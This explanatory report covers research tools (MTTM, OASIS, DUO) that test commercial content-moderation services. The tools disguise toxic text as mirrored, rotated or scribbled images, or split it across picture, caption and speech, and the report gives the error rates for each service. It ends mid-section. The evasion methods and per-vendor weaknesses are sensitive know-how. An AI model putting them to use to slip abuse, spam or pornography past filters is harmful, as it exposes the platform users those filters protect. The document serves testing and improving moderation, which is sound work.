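# Pinjia He and colleagues on testing image and multimedia content moderation: OASIS and DUO

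## How to test a moderation filter without labelled answers

OASIS and DUO are tools for testing the software that screens what people post online. Both came from a group based mostly at The Chinese University of Hong Kong, which included Pinjia He, a software engineering researcher at The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OASIS, which turns toxic text into altered pictures of that text. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes DUO, which splits a toxic sentence across a picture, written text and sound. With either tool, the researchers send the result to a commercial moderation service and check whether the service still flags it. In some settings, the services flagged none of the test cases.

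### What a moderation service does

A moderation service is software that labels user content, such as a comment, a photo or a video, as acceptable or not. The platform then acts on the label, usually by blocking the post or warning people before showing it. The largest platforms run their own software. Other companies can rent a service from a cloud provider such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent or Alibaba. The customer's program sends each post to the provider over the internet and gets a label back. In the DUO paper, Wang and colleagues cite Meta's statement that it removes millions of items a day from Facebook and Instagram, and that software detects more than 90% of them.

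Most commercial services of that period combined a neural network with hand-written rules. The network learns from labelled examples and can pick up on context, so it has some chance of catching an insult that contains no rude word. The rules are cruder, often just a list of banned words, but they are easy to extend. Baidu's service, for example, paired a deep neural network with a very long list of banned words. A list misses respelled words, however, and a network can misjudge inputs unlike its training examples.

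The researchers use "toxic content" for three kinds of material:

- abuse and hate speech, meaning attacks on particular people or on groups such as a religion, a nation or LGBT people;
- malicious advertising or spam, which includes phishing links, malware downloads and advertisements for illegal goods;
- pornography.

Not every service covers all of these categories. Missing a sales pitch does less harm than missing hate speech, but the error rates below are calculated separately for each category and are not weighted by harm.

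A computer stores a screenshot of a sentence as a grid of coloured dots, so a text filter can't read it directly. Optical character recognition (OCR) software first has to find the letter shapes in the grid and turn them into text, which the filter can then judge. The OASIS team built a research system this way to test alongside the commercial ones, using the open-source OCR program Tesseract and a text classifier. Either step can fail. If the OCR software misreads a banned word, the text filter receives gibberish and doesn't flag it.

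### The missing answer key

Testing a moderation filter requires posts whose correct label is already known. Software engineers call the difficulty of getting correct answers for new inputs the test oracle problem. Wang and colleagues point out in the DUO paper that developers have already used the good labelled collections of toxic multimedia posts to build their models. Labelling new posts takes a lot of manual work. A program can produce a thousand new pictures in minutes, but testers need a correct label for each one to tell whether the filter judged it correctly.

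Metamorphic testing avoids the need for labelled answers by comparing two of the software's answers instead of checking one. The tester changes an input in a way that should leave the answer unchanged, runs the software on both versions, and looks for a disagreement. The rule for how the two answers should relate is called the metamorphic relation. The group takes the technique from the computer scientists Tsong Yueh Chen, S. C. Cheung and Siu-Ming Yiu.

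Suppose a forum's moderation service enforces a ban on all praise of pineapple pizza. The tester types a seed sentence, "Pineapple pizza is delicious", and the service correctly labels it toxic. The tester then submits a picture of the same sentence. Turning words into a picture does not change what they mean, so the picture should get the same label. If the service labels the picture acceptable, the tester has found an error without anyone having to label the picture by hand.

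A disagreement shows only that one of the two labels is wrong. To say which one, the tester has to know that the seed really is toxic. The group therefore takes its seeds from published collections of toxic messages or, for DUO, assembles them from words in such collections. It also discards any seed that the service fails to flag as plain text, because the tester then cannot tell what effect the picture had. The method further assumes that the changed version still conveys its meaning to a human reader. No program can guarantee this, so the researchers ask people to rate samples of the test cases.

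The score that comes out of all this is the error finding rate (EFR):

EFR = (test cases that the service wrongly labels non-toxic ÷ test cases generated) × 100%

A tester might start with 50 sentences in praise of pineapple pizza. The service flags 40 of them when they are typed as text, so the tester drops the other 10 and makes one picture from each of the 40. The service then passes 30 of the pictures, so the EFR is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. A high EFR means that the testing tool works well and the service does poorly. The EFR doesn't count the 10 sentences that the service missed as text.

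### MTTM, the text-only predecessor

The group first applied this method to typed text. In *MTTM*, a paper for the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) began by studying how people disguise toxic messages. They sampled 2,000 messages from collections gathered on Twitter, a British forum about text-message spam, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and Chinese social media. Three annotators judged that 1,476 of the messages were toxic and that writers had deliberately altered 121 to get past a filter. From those 121, the researchers derived eleven metamorphic relations. Some change single characters, such as by replacing a letter with one that looks like it. Others change words, including the most common of the eleven, which swaps a word for one that sounds the same and appeared in 36.4% of the disguised messages. One relation works on whole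 passages and places the toxic sentence among harmless ones.

So the relations come from observed behaviour, which is a strength, but 121 messages is a small sample. The rarest trick on the list appears in one message (0.8%).

Wang and colleagues then tested three commercial text filters, from Google (Jigsaw's Perspective), Baidu and Huawei. The highest EFRs were 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei. (The Baidu figure comes from the paper's abstract; the detailed results include a slightly higher one, 52.2%.) Two academic models did no better, with highest EFRs of 91.2% for the abuse detector and 87.0% for the spam detector.

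These figures are maxima, each for one kind of alteration and one kind of toxic content, and the rates vary widely. On abusive text, Perspective's EFR ran from 19.4% for look-alike characters to 83.9% for abbreviations. Inserting a space into a word in abusive text got past Perspective 68.2% of the time but never got past Baidu or Huawei, so a vendor that anticipates an alteration can apparently block it completely. The researchers attribute Baidu's and Huawei's results to clean-up rules that run before the classifier, and they point to a Baidu patent that describes stripping unusual characters out of a text.

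There is some reason to be careful with the highest EFRs. In the detailed results, the peak for each of the three companies comes from replacing words with their initials, which is also the change most likely to make a message hard to understand. The human check was encouraging overall, with two annotators rating 1,100 altered sentences at an average of 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. But those averages cover all eleven relations, so they don't show how many of the abbreviated messages a person would still understand. Sound-alike words also produced high EFRs, at 73.4% for Google on abuse and 77.4% for Huawei.

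The discarded seeds are also useful because they show what each filter missed before any alteration. Perspective flagged 1,306 of 1,633 abusive sentences, Huawei's filter flagged 598 of 1,515, and Baidu's flagged only 280 of 1,000 spam messages. Some of the gap may reflect policy, since a vendor may define abuse or spam differently from the people who labelled the collection. Still, a customer who read only the EFRs would not learn that Huawei's filter passed most of the unaltered abusive sentences.

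MTTM also used the failures it found for retraining, as the later tools would do. The researchers added 300 test cases that had fooled an academic model to its training data. This reduced the model's EFRs to between 0% and 5.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary test data fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. They could not try this on the commercial filters, because customers can send posts and receive labels but cannot access the model. This restriction hardly affects metamorphic testing, which needs only the labels the filter returns.

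A filter for typed text is only part of the defence, because people can also post text in images such as screenshots. OASIS extends the MTTM approach to images, using relations drawn from a new survey of real pictures.

### An idea from logic solvers

DUO also draws on work unrelated to social media. Pinjia He and colleagues say that a method for testing logic solvers inspired it, and they kept that method's name, semantic fusion. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) looked for bugs in these solvers, which decide whether any values of the variables can make a logical formula true. Other software relies on the solvers, for example to verify that a program is correct, so a wrong answer can do damage beyond the solver itself. As with moderation filters, testing is difficult because nobody knows the right answer for a complicated new formula without solving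 it.

Their solution is to fuse two formulas whose answers are already known. Take "x > 0 and x > 1" as the first and "y < 0 and y < 1" as the second. Both can be true, for instance with x = 2 and y = −1. Now introduce a new variable, z = x + y. It follows that x equals z − y and that y equals z − x, so the tester can swap these expressions in at a few places and join the two formulas:

(x > 0 and z − y > 1) and (z − x < 0 and y < 1)

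The result looks more complicated, but it must have a solution, because the old values still work once z is set to 1. A solver that reports "no solution" has a bug. Over four months, Winterer and colleagues reported 57 bugs in two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4. The developers confirmed 45 of them and fixed 41.

DUO borrows the central idea of building a new input from old ones so that the tester already knows the right answer. In the pizza example, DUO might show a photograph of a pineapple pizza next to the word "delicious". The photograph and the word break the forum's rule only when combined, and the tester knows the combination breaks it because both parts came from a banned sentence.

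The analogy is looser than the shared name suggests. Winterer and colleagues fuse two formulas with the same answer and prove mathematically that the fused formula keeps that answer. DUO's parts can be harmless separately, and its claim that the whole is "toxic by construction" depends on viewers combining the parts as intended, which only a survey of people can support.

### Pinjia He's part in the work

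Pinjia He worked in more traditional software engineering before he turned to moderation. According to The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen's profile *HE, Pinjia*, he did his doctorate at The Chinese University of Hong Kong from 2013 to 2018, spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, and is now an assistant professor and assistant dean for research in Shenzhen. Much of his early work was on logs, the records that programs keep of their activity, and how to detect problems in them automatically. In *About Me*, he names Michael Lyu as his doctoral supervisor and Zhendong Su as his mentor in Zurich. Lyu co-wrote MTTM, OASIS and DUO, and Su co-wrote the solver paper.

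In Zurich, He turned to machine translation, where the oracle problem is at least as bad because a sentence has many acceptable translations. He, Meister and Su (2019) justify the effort in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* by citing uses such as describing symptoms to a foreign doctor. They test the relation that replacing one word of a sentence with a similar word should normally leave the structure of the translation unchanged. Starting from 200 sentences, they found 64 faulty translations from Google Translate and 70 from Bing. Gupta, He, Meister and Su (2020) did the reverse in a follow-up, *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, looking for sentences with different meanings that received the same translation.

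The moderation papers followed in 2023, and Pinjia He's publication list, *Selected/Recent Publications*, also includes a 2024 paper on language model safety, about conversing with GPT-4 in cipher. Wenxuan Wang, the first author of all three moderation papers and at the time a doctoral student of Lyu's, connects the two subjects in his thesis, *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024). Wang treats moderation software as a safeguard for language models and includes MTTM among his tests of language model safety.

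Pinjia He is the corresponding author of DUO, as he was of MTTM. OASIS has seven authors, including He, and its corresponding author is Jiazhen Gu. At the end of the DUO paper, He and his co-authors say they hope the testing will expose defects in current moderation software and help developers improve it.

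## How OASIS turns toxic text into altered pictures

People can disguise a sentence in more ways in a screenshot than in a typed comment. They can respell a word in either, but a screenshot can also have an odd typeface, bent lines or a scribble across the letters, without any change to the wording. OASIS imitates disguises like these. Wang and colleagues presented it on 14 September 2023 at ASE, a conference on automated software engineering. As with MTTM, they started by looking at what people were already posting.

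### The 240 disguised pictures

The team collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram, the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo and the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba. Three annotators, all proficient in English and Chinese, took training for the task and then labelled every image independently. They answered two questions: whether the image was toxic, and whether someone had deliberately altered it to get past a moderation service. The majority answer counted. Only 240 images, or 4.8%, got a yes to both. (The paper's abstract calls all 5,000 toxic, although deciding that was part of the annotators' job.)

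Wang and colleagues found 21 kinds of alteration in the 240 images. Scribbling over the text was the most common, at 46.3%. The next most common were text running from right to left (14.9%), blurring (14.6%), rotating the whole picture (7.9%), mirroring it (7.5%) and placing it among harmless pictures (5.4%). None of the other fifteen reached 4%, and seven of them appeared in only one picture each (0.4%). The shares add up to 114.6% because some images had several alterations.

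These shares may be skewed. The sample could not include pictures that the platforms had already removed, so it probably favours disguises that worked. The annotators also had to guess at motives, since a screenshot can be blurry by accident.

### The 21 relations

Each alteration became a metamorphic relation. The researchers wanted every relation to preserve the meaning, resemble something real users do, and have a clear definition. They sorted the 21 relations by the point at which a person would make the change. The paper demonstrates them on a harmless seed, "This is a toxic sentence".

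- Five relations change the characters. One shrinks the word "toxic" until it is much smaller than the words around it. Another turns every letter by a different random angle.
- Seven change the layout and leave the characters alone. The sentence may run down the page instead of across it, or sit among many harmless words, with red circles around the ones to read.
- Nine change the finished picture. OASIS may flip the picture as a mirror would, or lay a drawing of scribbles over it.

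One of the more elaborate relations, the word cloud, builds large letters out of small harmless words, so that many copies of "good" form the outline of "bad". Another puts every other character of a sentence in one frame of an animated picture and the rest in a second frame. A viewer sees the whole sentence if the frames alternate fast enough, but a service that checks one frame at a time gets only half the characters.

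Each test case gets a single alteration, except in one test of combinations. This keeps the picture readable and lets the tester compare alterations.

### Can people still read the pictures?

To check that the altered pictures still conveyed the toxic meaning to people, the team generated ten with each relation, 210 in all, and recruited 20 raters through a Chinese survey platform. The raters scored two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the picture was toxic, and that real users might alter a picture this way. The average was 4.46 for toxicity and 4.05 for realism. Agreement between the raters was high, with a kappa of 0.81. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

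The averages are reassuring about the set as a whole, but one bad relation might barely lower them. If every rater had given all ten mirrored pictures the lowest toxicity score, the other 200 pictures would have needed to average only 4.63 for the overall average to be 4.46.

Wang and colleagues describe mirrored text as hard for people to understand, and they expect readers to flip the picture back with photo-editing software. They say something similar about rotated pictures, although a reader can turn the phone to read those. A mirrored insult therefore reaches only readers who are willing to flip it. Some evidently are, since 7.5% of the disguised pictures in the pilot used mirroring, but a casual reader scrolling past would probably miss the insult, as the software does.

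### The test of March 2023

Wang and colleagues ran OASIS on five commercial services as they stood on 1 March 2023: Google Cloud Vision and the image moderation services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. They also tested their academic model, which pairs Tesseract with HateXplain, a public abuse classifier. The seeds came from six public collections, including English tweets, Chinese spam messages and passages from Chinese online novels. The team tested all six systems on abusive text but only the three Chinese services on spam. They did not test the academic model on pornography or spam because they found no public classifier for either.

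The headline result is an EFR of "up to 100%". On abusive text alone, every system missed all the test cases for at least one alteration. The other results vary widely. The table gives the EFRs on abusive text for four of the 21 alterations and how often each alteration appeared in the pilot study.

| Alteration | Share of pilot images | Google | Microsoft | Alibaba | Baidu | Tencent | Academic model |
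|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribbling over the text | 46.3% | 6% | 18% | 34% | 34% | 12% | 76% |
| Mirroring the picture | 7.5% | 100% | 86% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotating single characters | 0.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Rotating the whole picture | 7.9% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 100% | 18% | 100% |

It is not certain which functions of the Google and Microsoft services the team tested, so the figures for those two need extra care. The results also include no EFR for unaltered pictures of text, so they don't separate the effect of the alteration from the effect of using a picture at all. This may not matter much for the commercial services, because each had an EFR of 4% or less on abusive text for at least one alteration and so must have been able to read and judge ordinary pictures of text. The academic model's EFR never fell below 44%, and it may well have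 struggled with unaltered pictures too.

As a further check, the researchers gathered 150 hateful, pornographic and advertising images from the internet. The five services detected 97.8% of them on average, so most of the failures came from the alterations.

### Where the reading breaks down

Rotating a picture turns every letter by the same angle, so software that works out the angle can turn the picture back and read it normally. Four of the five commercial services apparently did something like this. When each letter has its own angle, no single rotation straightens them all. Rotating the picture also can't restore letters that have been mirrored.

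More recent tests of text-reading software fit this explanation. In *Seeing Straight* (2025), Goswami, Ravi and colleagues rotated scanned receipts so that they were spread evenly over four orientations, including upright. Tesseract extracted 49% of the required fields correctly from upright receipts and 24% from the rotated set. It returned to 49% when a small program detected each page's orientation and straightened it first. Another reader, docTR, fell from 65% to 16%, about what one would expect if it could read only the quarter of the receipts that were still upright. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger general-purpose model, barely changed (70.1% to 69.7%). Baidu's 100% EFR on rotated pictures may therefore have been easy to fix by straightening the pictures first.

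Mirrored text remains harder to read. In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that takes both pictures and text, on 100 pairs of pictures. Each pair showed the same words in the same place, normal in one picture and mirrored in the other. The model read the normal text with 99% accuracy and the mirrored text with 2%, but it located the words equally well, with about 92% overlap between the area it marked and the true area in both cases.

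Cao and colleagues also tried 21 general-purpose models on real pictures with hard-to-read text. Twenty of them did worse on mirrored text than on rotated text, and the other did equally badly on both. Gemini 3.6 Flash correctly answered 65.7% of the questions about rotated text but only 23.3% of those about mirrored text. GLM-5.3-Flash did best on mirrored text, at 43.3%. The samples are small (35 rotated and 30 mirrored pictures), and none of the models is a moderation service. But mirrored text was still a problem for good text readers more than three years after the OASIS test. Even without a better text reader, a moderation service could check a flipped copy of each picture as well as the original. Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, a step that undoes alterations before the check.

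Other failures that OASIS found have little to do with letter shapes. One relation splits a sentence over several lines and aligns them alternately to the left and right, but keeps the letters normal. Google missed 98% of these abusive sentences, Microsoft and Baidu missed all of them, and Tencent missed none. The services that missed them probably read the words but failed to put them together in the right order.

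The judging step can fail too. When OASIS hid abusive sentences among harmless words, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba each missed at least 94% of them. Baidu missed only 2%, but it missed 96% of spam hidden in the same way. Baidu's long list of banned words plausibly explains the difference, because a list catches a slur whatever words surround it, but spam often contains no banned words.

Each service also had different weaknesses. Drawing lines through the text always got abuse past Tencent but never past Baidu. Surrounding the picture with landscape photographs always worked on Google but never on Microsoft. A customer could not predict one company's weaknesses from another's, and a platform that used two services together would have caught much more than either one alone.

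Many of the academic model's errors came from its text reader, as the tests with unusual fonts show. The model missed every abusive sentence in a semi-cursive font, while the commercial services missed between 2% and 30%.

Wang and colleagues also tried combining alterations, as some people in the pilot study had done. On abuse, this raised the EFR to 94% for Alibaba and 98% for Baidu, far above their averages for single alterations. But Google's EFR was 58%, close to its single-alteration average of 56%, and Tencent's was 34%, below its average of 41%. The paper does not list which alterations were combined. If a service could already handle most of them, combining them might not have made much difference.

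### Weighting the alterations by how often people use them

"Up to 100%" describes each service's worst alteration. A plain average over all 21 alterations gives rotating single characters, which appeared in one pilot picture, the same weight as scribbling, which appeared in 111. A platform would probably rather know how well a service handles the mix of alterations that people use.

The two tables in the OASIS paper allow a rough estimate. For each alteration, multiply its share in the pilot study by the service's EFR on abusive text. Then add up the results and divide by the sum of the shares, 114.6%. For Google the largest terms are:

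- blurring: 14.6 × 90 = 1,314
- mirroring: 7.5 × 100 = 750
- placing the picture among harmless ones: 5.4 × 100 = 540
- drawing lines through the text: 3.8 × 78 ≈ 296
- scribbling: 46.3 × 6 ≈ 278

All 21 terms add up to about 3,971, and 3,971 ÷ 114.6 ≈ 35%. By this report's own calculation, then, Google's frequency-weighted EFR on abuse is about 35%, compared with a plain average of about 56%. The same calculation for the other services gives:

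| Service | Highest EFR on abuse | Plain average of 21 alterations | Weighted by pilot shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 100% | 56% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 48% | 33% |
| Alibaba | 100% | 62% | 52% |
| Baidu | 100% | 57% | 48% |
| Tencent | 100% | 41% | 36% |

The weighted figures are lower for every service, mainly because scribbling is so common and the commercial services handled it fairly well. Missing a third to a half of disguised abuse is still a serious failure, because the filters would have flagged the same words typed as text.

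The estimate depends on the pilot study, which mixed English with Chinese and abuse with spam and pornography. Abusive pictures alone could have a different mix of disguises. Scribbling also has 40% of the weight, and its EFR depends on how heavily the scribbles cover the words. OASIS lays a prepared drawing over each sentence and resizes it to fit. If people's real scribbles raised Google's EFR on scribbled pictures from 6% to 30%, its weighted figure would rise to about 44%.

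### A 2026 test with photographs

OASIS tests pictures of words, while Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, studied a related question about unsafe images in general, most of them photographs. In July 2026 they reported on about 600,000 queries to three commercial services: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google's SafeSearch. They altered the images in seven simple ways: two kinds of blur, two kinds of random speckling, conversion to grey, swapping the colour channels, and inverting the colours as in a photographic negative.

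To compare the three services, they took 1,000 pornographic images and, for each service, kept the ones it flagged before any alteration. That left 912 images for OpenAI, 962 for Amazon and 985 for Google. The score is the share of these images that the service passed as safe after they were altered. It is much like the EFR, but starts with flagged pictures instead of flagged sentences.

Enough blur or speckling will ruin any picture. When Alecci and colleagues raised the strength step by step, one kind of speckling eventually got every flagged image past OpenAI's service, but a filter doesn't need to catch pictures that no one can make out. So for the comparison they used the strongest version of each image that still met a chosen minimum similarity score, which compares the structure of two images at several scales and gives identical images a 1. With the minimum at 0.6, scattering black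 and white dots over the picture got 45.5% of the flagged images past Amazon, 31.7% past Google and 30.4% past OpenAI.

This limit applies only to the four adjustable alterations. Inverting the colours has no strength to adjust, so Alecci and colleagues simply applied it once:

| Service | Flagged images passed as safe after colour inversion |
|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 43.97% |
| Google SafeSearch | 6.29% |
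| OpenAI omni-moderation | 8.11% |

Alecci and colleagues say people can still recognise the inverted images. This seems right for a photographic negative, though they did not survey raters as the OASIS team did. Converting the images to grey or swapping their colour channels had much less effect, with no rate above 4.2% for any of the three services.

OpenAI's service did worse on other material. After colour inversion, it missed 34.7% of the images it had previously flagged in a set covering sexual content, violence and self-harm, and 21.5% of those it had flagged in a set of memes. The memes most resemble OASIS's test cases because their meaning often depends on words inside the picture. But the service had flagged only 1,337 of the 11,605 memes before inversion. Its hate and harassment categories cover typed text but not images, so a meme whose only offence was hateful wording would normally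 not have entered the test.

Comparing Google's 6.29% with the 2023 figures doesn't show that image moderation has improved. Google is the only company in both studies, one study used sentences and the other photographs, and blurring is the only alteration they clearly share. The choice of alteration alone can greatly change the result. In March 2023, Google's EFR on pornographic text was 0% for rotated pictures and 100% for mirrored ones.

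## How DUO splits a toxic sentence between picture, text and sound

An OASIS picture still contains the whole toxic sentence, so software that can read the altered letters can recover all of it. DUO splits the sentence into parts that the viewer has to put back together. Wang and colleagues presented DUO on 19 July 2023 at ISSTA, a conference on software testing, two months before OASIS.

### One sentence, step by step

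Take "Martians are lazy" as a harmless stand-in for hate speech. DUO builds such sentences itself, using one template for each kind of toxic content:

- abuse and hate speech: "A is/are B", where A is a group and B is a negative word;
- malicious advertising: "A: B", where A is a product and B is contact information, such as a phone number;
- pornography: "A your/my B", where A is a verb and B is a part of the body.

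The words come from six collections of toxic material, one in English and one in Chinese for each category. DUO picks the 20 most typical words from each collection, meaning those that are common there but rare in ordinary text. Language-analysis software then checks that each word fits its slot. A word like "Martians" has to name a group, and a word like "lazy" has to be a noun or adjective with a negative tone.

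"Martians" and "lazy" now form a keyword pair. DUO makes 100 pairs for each of the three categories in each of the two languages, or 600 in all. The pairs reuse many words. The 100 hate-speech pairs in one language fill 200 slots from only 20 candidate words, so each word used appears at least ten times on average. If a service reacts strongly to one of those words, the results of many test cases change.

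DUO then converts the halves to different modalities, the researchers' term for channels of information. To turn "Martians" into a picture, it takes the top five results of a Google image search and keeps those in which Baidu's image recognition identifies a Martian as the main object. To turn "lazy" into sound, it uses a text-to-speech program. The linking word "are" goes into the text or the sound.

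DUO then joins the parts again, a step the researchers call semantic fusion. For a still image, it writes "are lazy" on the photograph of the Martian. It makes the words about as large as the Martian, outlines the letters to make them stand out, and looks for a place where they cover little of it. The words must also go below the Martian or to its right, because people read from top to bottom and from left to right. If the words were above it, the picture would read "are lazy Martians". If DUO finds no suitable place, it drops the pair.

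In a video, DUO orders the parts of the sentence by time instead of position. The Martian appears first, and then the words "are lazy" appear on the screen or a voice speaks them. If a voice speaks the first half of the sentence, the screen stays blank until it finishes. A video can also use all three modalities, with a picture of the Martian, the written word "are" and the spoken word "lazy". The test depends on this order because the seed's label applies to the video only if a viewer can recover the sentence.

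Finally, DUO compares the service's label for the image or video with its label for the typed sentence, as OASIS does, and drops any seed that the service fails to flag as text. For example, Baidu flagged 89 of the 100 hate-speech seeds and Alibaba flagged 74.

### Do viewers recover the sentence?

To find out, Wang and colleagues asked people to rate 240 test cases. For each category and language there were ten images and thirty videos, with ten videos for each pairing of two modalities. Twenty native speakers of English and twenty of Chinese scored three statements on the same five-point scale as the OASIS raters:

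| Statement | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| It means the same as the seed sentence | 4.46 | 4.59 |
| It is toxic | 4.19 | 4.29 |
| Internet users would post something like this | 3.96 | 4.15 |

The raters agreed closely (kappa 0.84 and 0.81). Some toxicity scores were low because the image search had returned a lovely cartoon, which made the insult seem milder.

These scores support the claim that the test cases are toxic, but the check was lenient. Raters had to know the seed sentence to answer the first question, and someone who has just read "Martians are lazy" will find it in a captioned picture of a Martian more easily than someone scrolling past. The sample also left out videos that use all three modalities, which produced some of the highest error rates.

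### Judging the parts separately or together

A moderation service can handle a picture with a caption in two ways. It can judge each part separately and combine the verdicts, for instance flagging the post if either part is toxic. Or it can combine what it extracts from both parts, then judge the result. Separate judgement is convenient because the service can use the software best suited to each part. But a photograph of a Martian and the caption "are lazy" are each acceptable alone, so a service that judges them separately may miss the insult they form together.

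Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, give an example of a meaning that exists only when picture and text are combined. The caption "look how many people love you" is mean over a picture of a tumbleweed but kind over a picture of a crowd. Changing "love" to "hate" makes the tumbleweed meme harmless and, by the same logic, the crowd meme mean.

Separate scores can't sort these four memes, even if the service adds them up. Suppose it gives each picture and each caption a number and flags a meme when the sum exceeds a limit L. To get all four right, it needs:

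- tumbleweed + love > L
- crowd + hate > L
- tumbleweed + hate ≤ L
- crowd + love ≤ L

Adding the first two lines shows that the four numbers must total more than 2L, but adding the last two shows that they must total at most 2L. No numbers can satisfy all four lines, so the service has to consider the picture and the caption together.

Kiela and colleagues built a collection of 10,000 memes around such cases. On a test set where guessing gives 50% accuracy, a model that saw only the text reached 62.8%. Averaging its output with a picture model's raised this only to 63.2%. The best model that processed picture and text jointly reached 69.5%, and trained people reached 84.7%. General-purpose models have since improved, but memes remain hard for them. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, was 78.8% accurate on 354 images from a different meme collection.

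DUO's test cases are simpler than the tumbleweed example. A service could name the object in the photograph, read the caption, combine them into "Martians are lazy" and pass that sentence to its text filter, which has already flagged it.

### The test of November 2022

Wang and colleagues tested the services of Google, Amazon, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba in the latest versions available on 1 November 2022. Google and Amazon got English test cases and the other three got Chinese ones. The researchers skipped categories that a service did not offer. These are the EFRs for still images:

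| Service | Abuse and hate speech | Pornography | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | not tested | 77.18% | not tested |
| Amazon | 91.7% | 78.82% | not tested |
| Baidu | 99.55% | 96.49% | 99.78% |
| Tencent | not tested | 76.77% | 99.29% |
| Alibaba | 76.50% | 33.14% | 65.46% |

Baidu's highest EFR was 99.78%, which means it caught one image out of 455 if each of its 91 advertising seeds produced five images. Two research models that the team trained on the memes of Kiela and colleagues and on a collection of advertisements had EFRs between 75.3% and 94.1%.

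The video results are more extreme and less regular. Tencent missed every test case in all four combinations of modalities, on both abuse and pornography. (Its video service did not cover advertising.) Google and Amazon did not analyse sound, so they got only videos with a picture and text. Google missed 100% of the pornographic ones. Amazon missed 91.38% of those and 89% of the abusive ones. Baidu and Alibaba covered everything:

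| Parts of the video | Baidu: abuse | Baidu: pornography | Baidu: advertising | Alibaba: abuse | Alibaba: pornography | Alibaba: advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and text | 71.91% | 50.53% | 0% | 60.81% | 60% | 100% |
| Picture and sound | 100% | 91.58% | 5.49% | 54.05% | 55.29% | 100% |
| Sound and text | 32.58% | 10.53% | 0% | 81.08% | 58.82% | 100% |
| All three | 76.67% | 55.79% | 7.61% | 97.29% | 97.64% | 100% |

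Baidu did best when both halves of the sentence were words, one spoken and one written, and worst when it had to connect a picture with a voice. Alibaba shows no such pattern, but its result for videos with all three modalities is odd. These videos differ from those with picture and sound mainly in the linking word, which is written on the screen instead of spoken. Alibaba missed 40 of 74 abuse videos when the word was spoken and 72 when it was written. The same change lowered Baidu's EFR. Unless the two sets of videos also differed in some other way, moving a word with almost no meaning affected both services' results.

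A smaller side test suggests that splitting the sentences caused most of the services' failures. The researchers took 20 seeds from each category and put each whole sentence into one modality. On average, the services caught 94.7% of the videos that showed the sentence as text and 84.2% of those that played it as speech. If Tencent was included in the average, its own rate for text can't have been far below 70%, even if the others caught everything. So Tencent's software could apparently detect a whole sentence shown as text, but it missed every sentence that DUO had split. In another side test, moving the picture and text from the left of the screen to the right got only 3.2% of the videos past the services.

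### One half may be enough

A high EFR is fairly easy to interpret. The service recognized the sentence as toxic but did not flag either half or the combination. A low EFR is harder to interpret, because one half alone may have triggered the flag.

Baidu's results on advertising are the clearest case. Half of every advertising seed is contact information, so a service that flags any video with a phone number would catch nearly all of these advertisements without connecting the number to a product. That could explain why Baidu's video service had an EFR of 0% when its image service missed 99.78% of similar advertisements. The researchers conclude only that Baidu uses different algorithms for video and images. Alibaba's 33.14% on pornographic images is open to the same doubt, since the service may flag a photograph of a body part regardless of its caption.

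The DUO paper doesn't report a control that submits the two halves separately. Such a control would have been easy to run. It would submit the picture of the Martian and the caption separately, and count only the pairs in which both pass. A stricter control would also submit "Martians are friendly", which a service should let through. Kiela and colleagues built this kind of check into their collection. For most hateful memes, they looked for a replacement picture and a replacement caption, each of which would make the meme harmless. They also removed memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful whatever picture it appears with.

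Other tests show that the worry is realistic. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, took 144 memes that OpenAI's model had refused to analyse and sent the pictures again without the text. The model refused 72 of them again. They did not send the text alone, so the other 72 refusals could have come from the text or from its combination with the picture. According to *VLSBench* (2024), many safety tests that pair a picture with a typed question describe the danger in the question, so a model can pass without looking at the picture.

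### The case for simple templates

Wang and colleagues concede that using one template per category is simple. But they say that simple templates already found many errors, that the companies reported the test cases to be highly effective, and that other testers can use more complicated templates and other seeds. They leave more varied templates and more lifelike generated pictures to future work.

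This is a good defence if the aim is to find bugs. A plain insult that gets past a filter embarrasses the vendor more than a subtle one, and a developer can see at once what went wrong. The defence is weaker if one wants to know how well a service understands pictures and words together, because DUO spells out its insult in order, while people who post memes often rely on irony or on knowledge that no label for the picture would supply.

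### When sound alone fails

Wang and Lyu worked on sound again, without Pinjia He, in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's tool, MTAM, keeps the sentence whole and alters the recording. The team examined 2,000 clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok and derived 14 metamorphic relations, such as changing the speed or pitch, adding an echo, or stuttering over the offensive word.

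They tested services from Gladia, AssemblyAI, Baidu, Nextdata and Tencent, and report EFRs of "up to" 16.7% for Nextdata and 51.1% for Tencent. In the detailed results they call these figures averages, which fits better because single alterations reached 100% for both Baidu and Tencent. Shifting a voice towards one loudspeaker changes none of the words, but it got 50.6% of insults past Baidu and none past Gladia, AssemblyAI or Nextdata.

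Audio moderation was weak even on unaltered recordings. Tencent flagged only 33 of 100 spam recordings and 53 of 100 pornographic ones. DUO's spoken halves are clean synthetic speech, so they are probably easier to moderate than real users' recordings.

### Parts that are harmless alone

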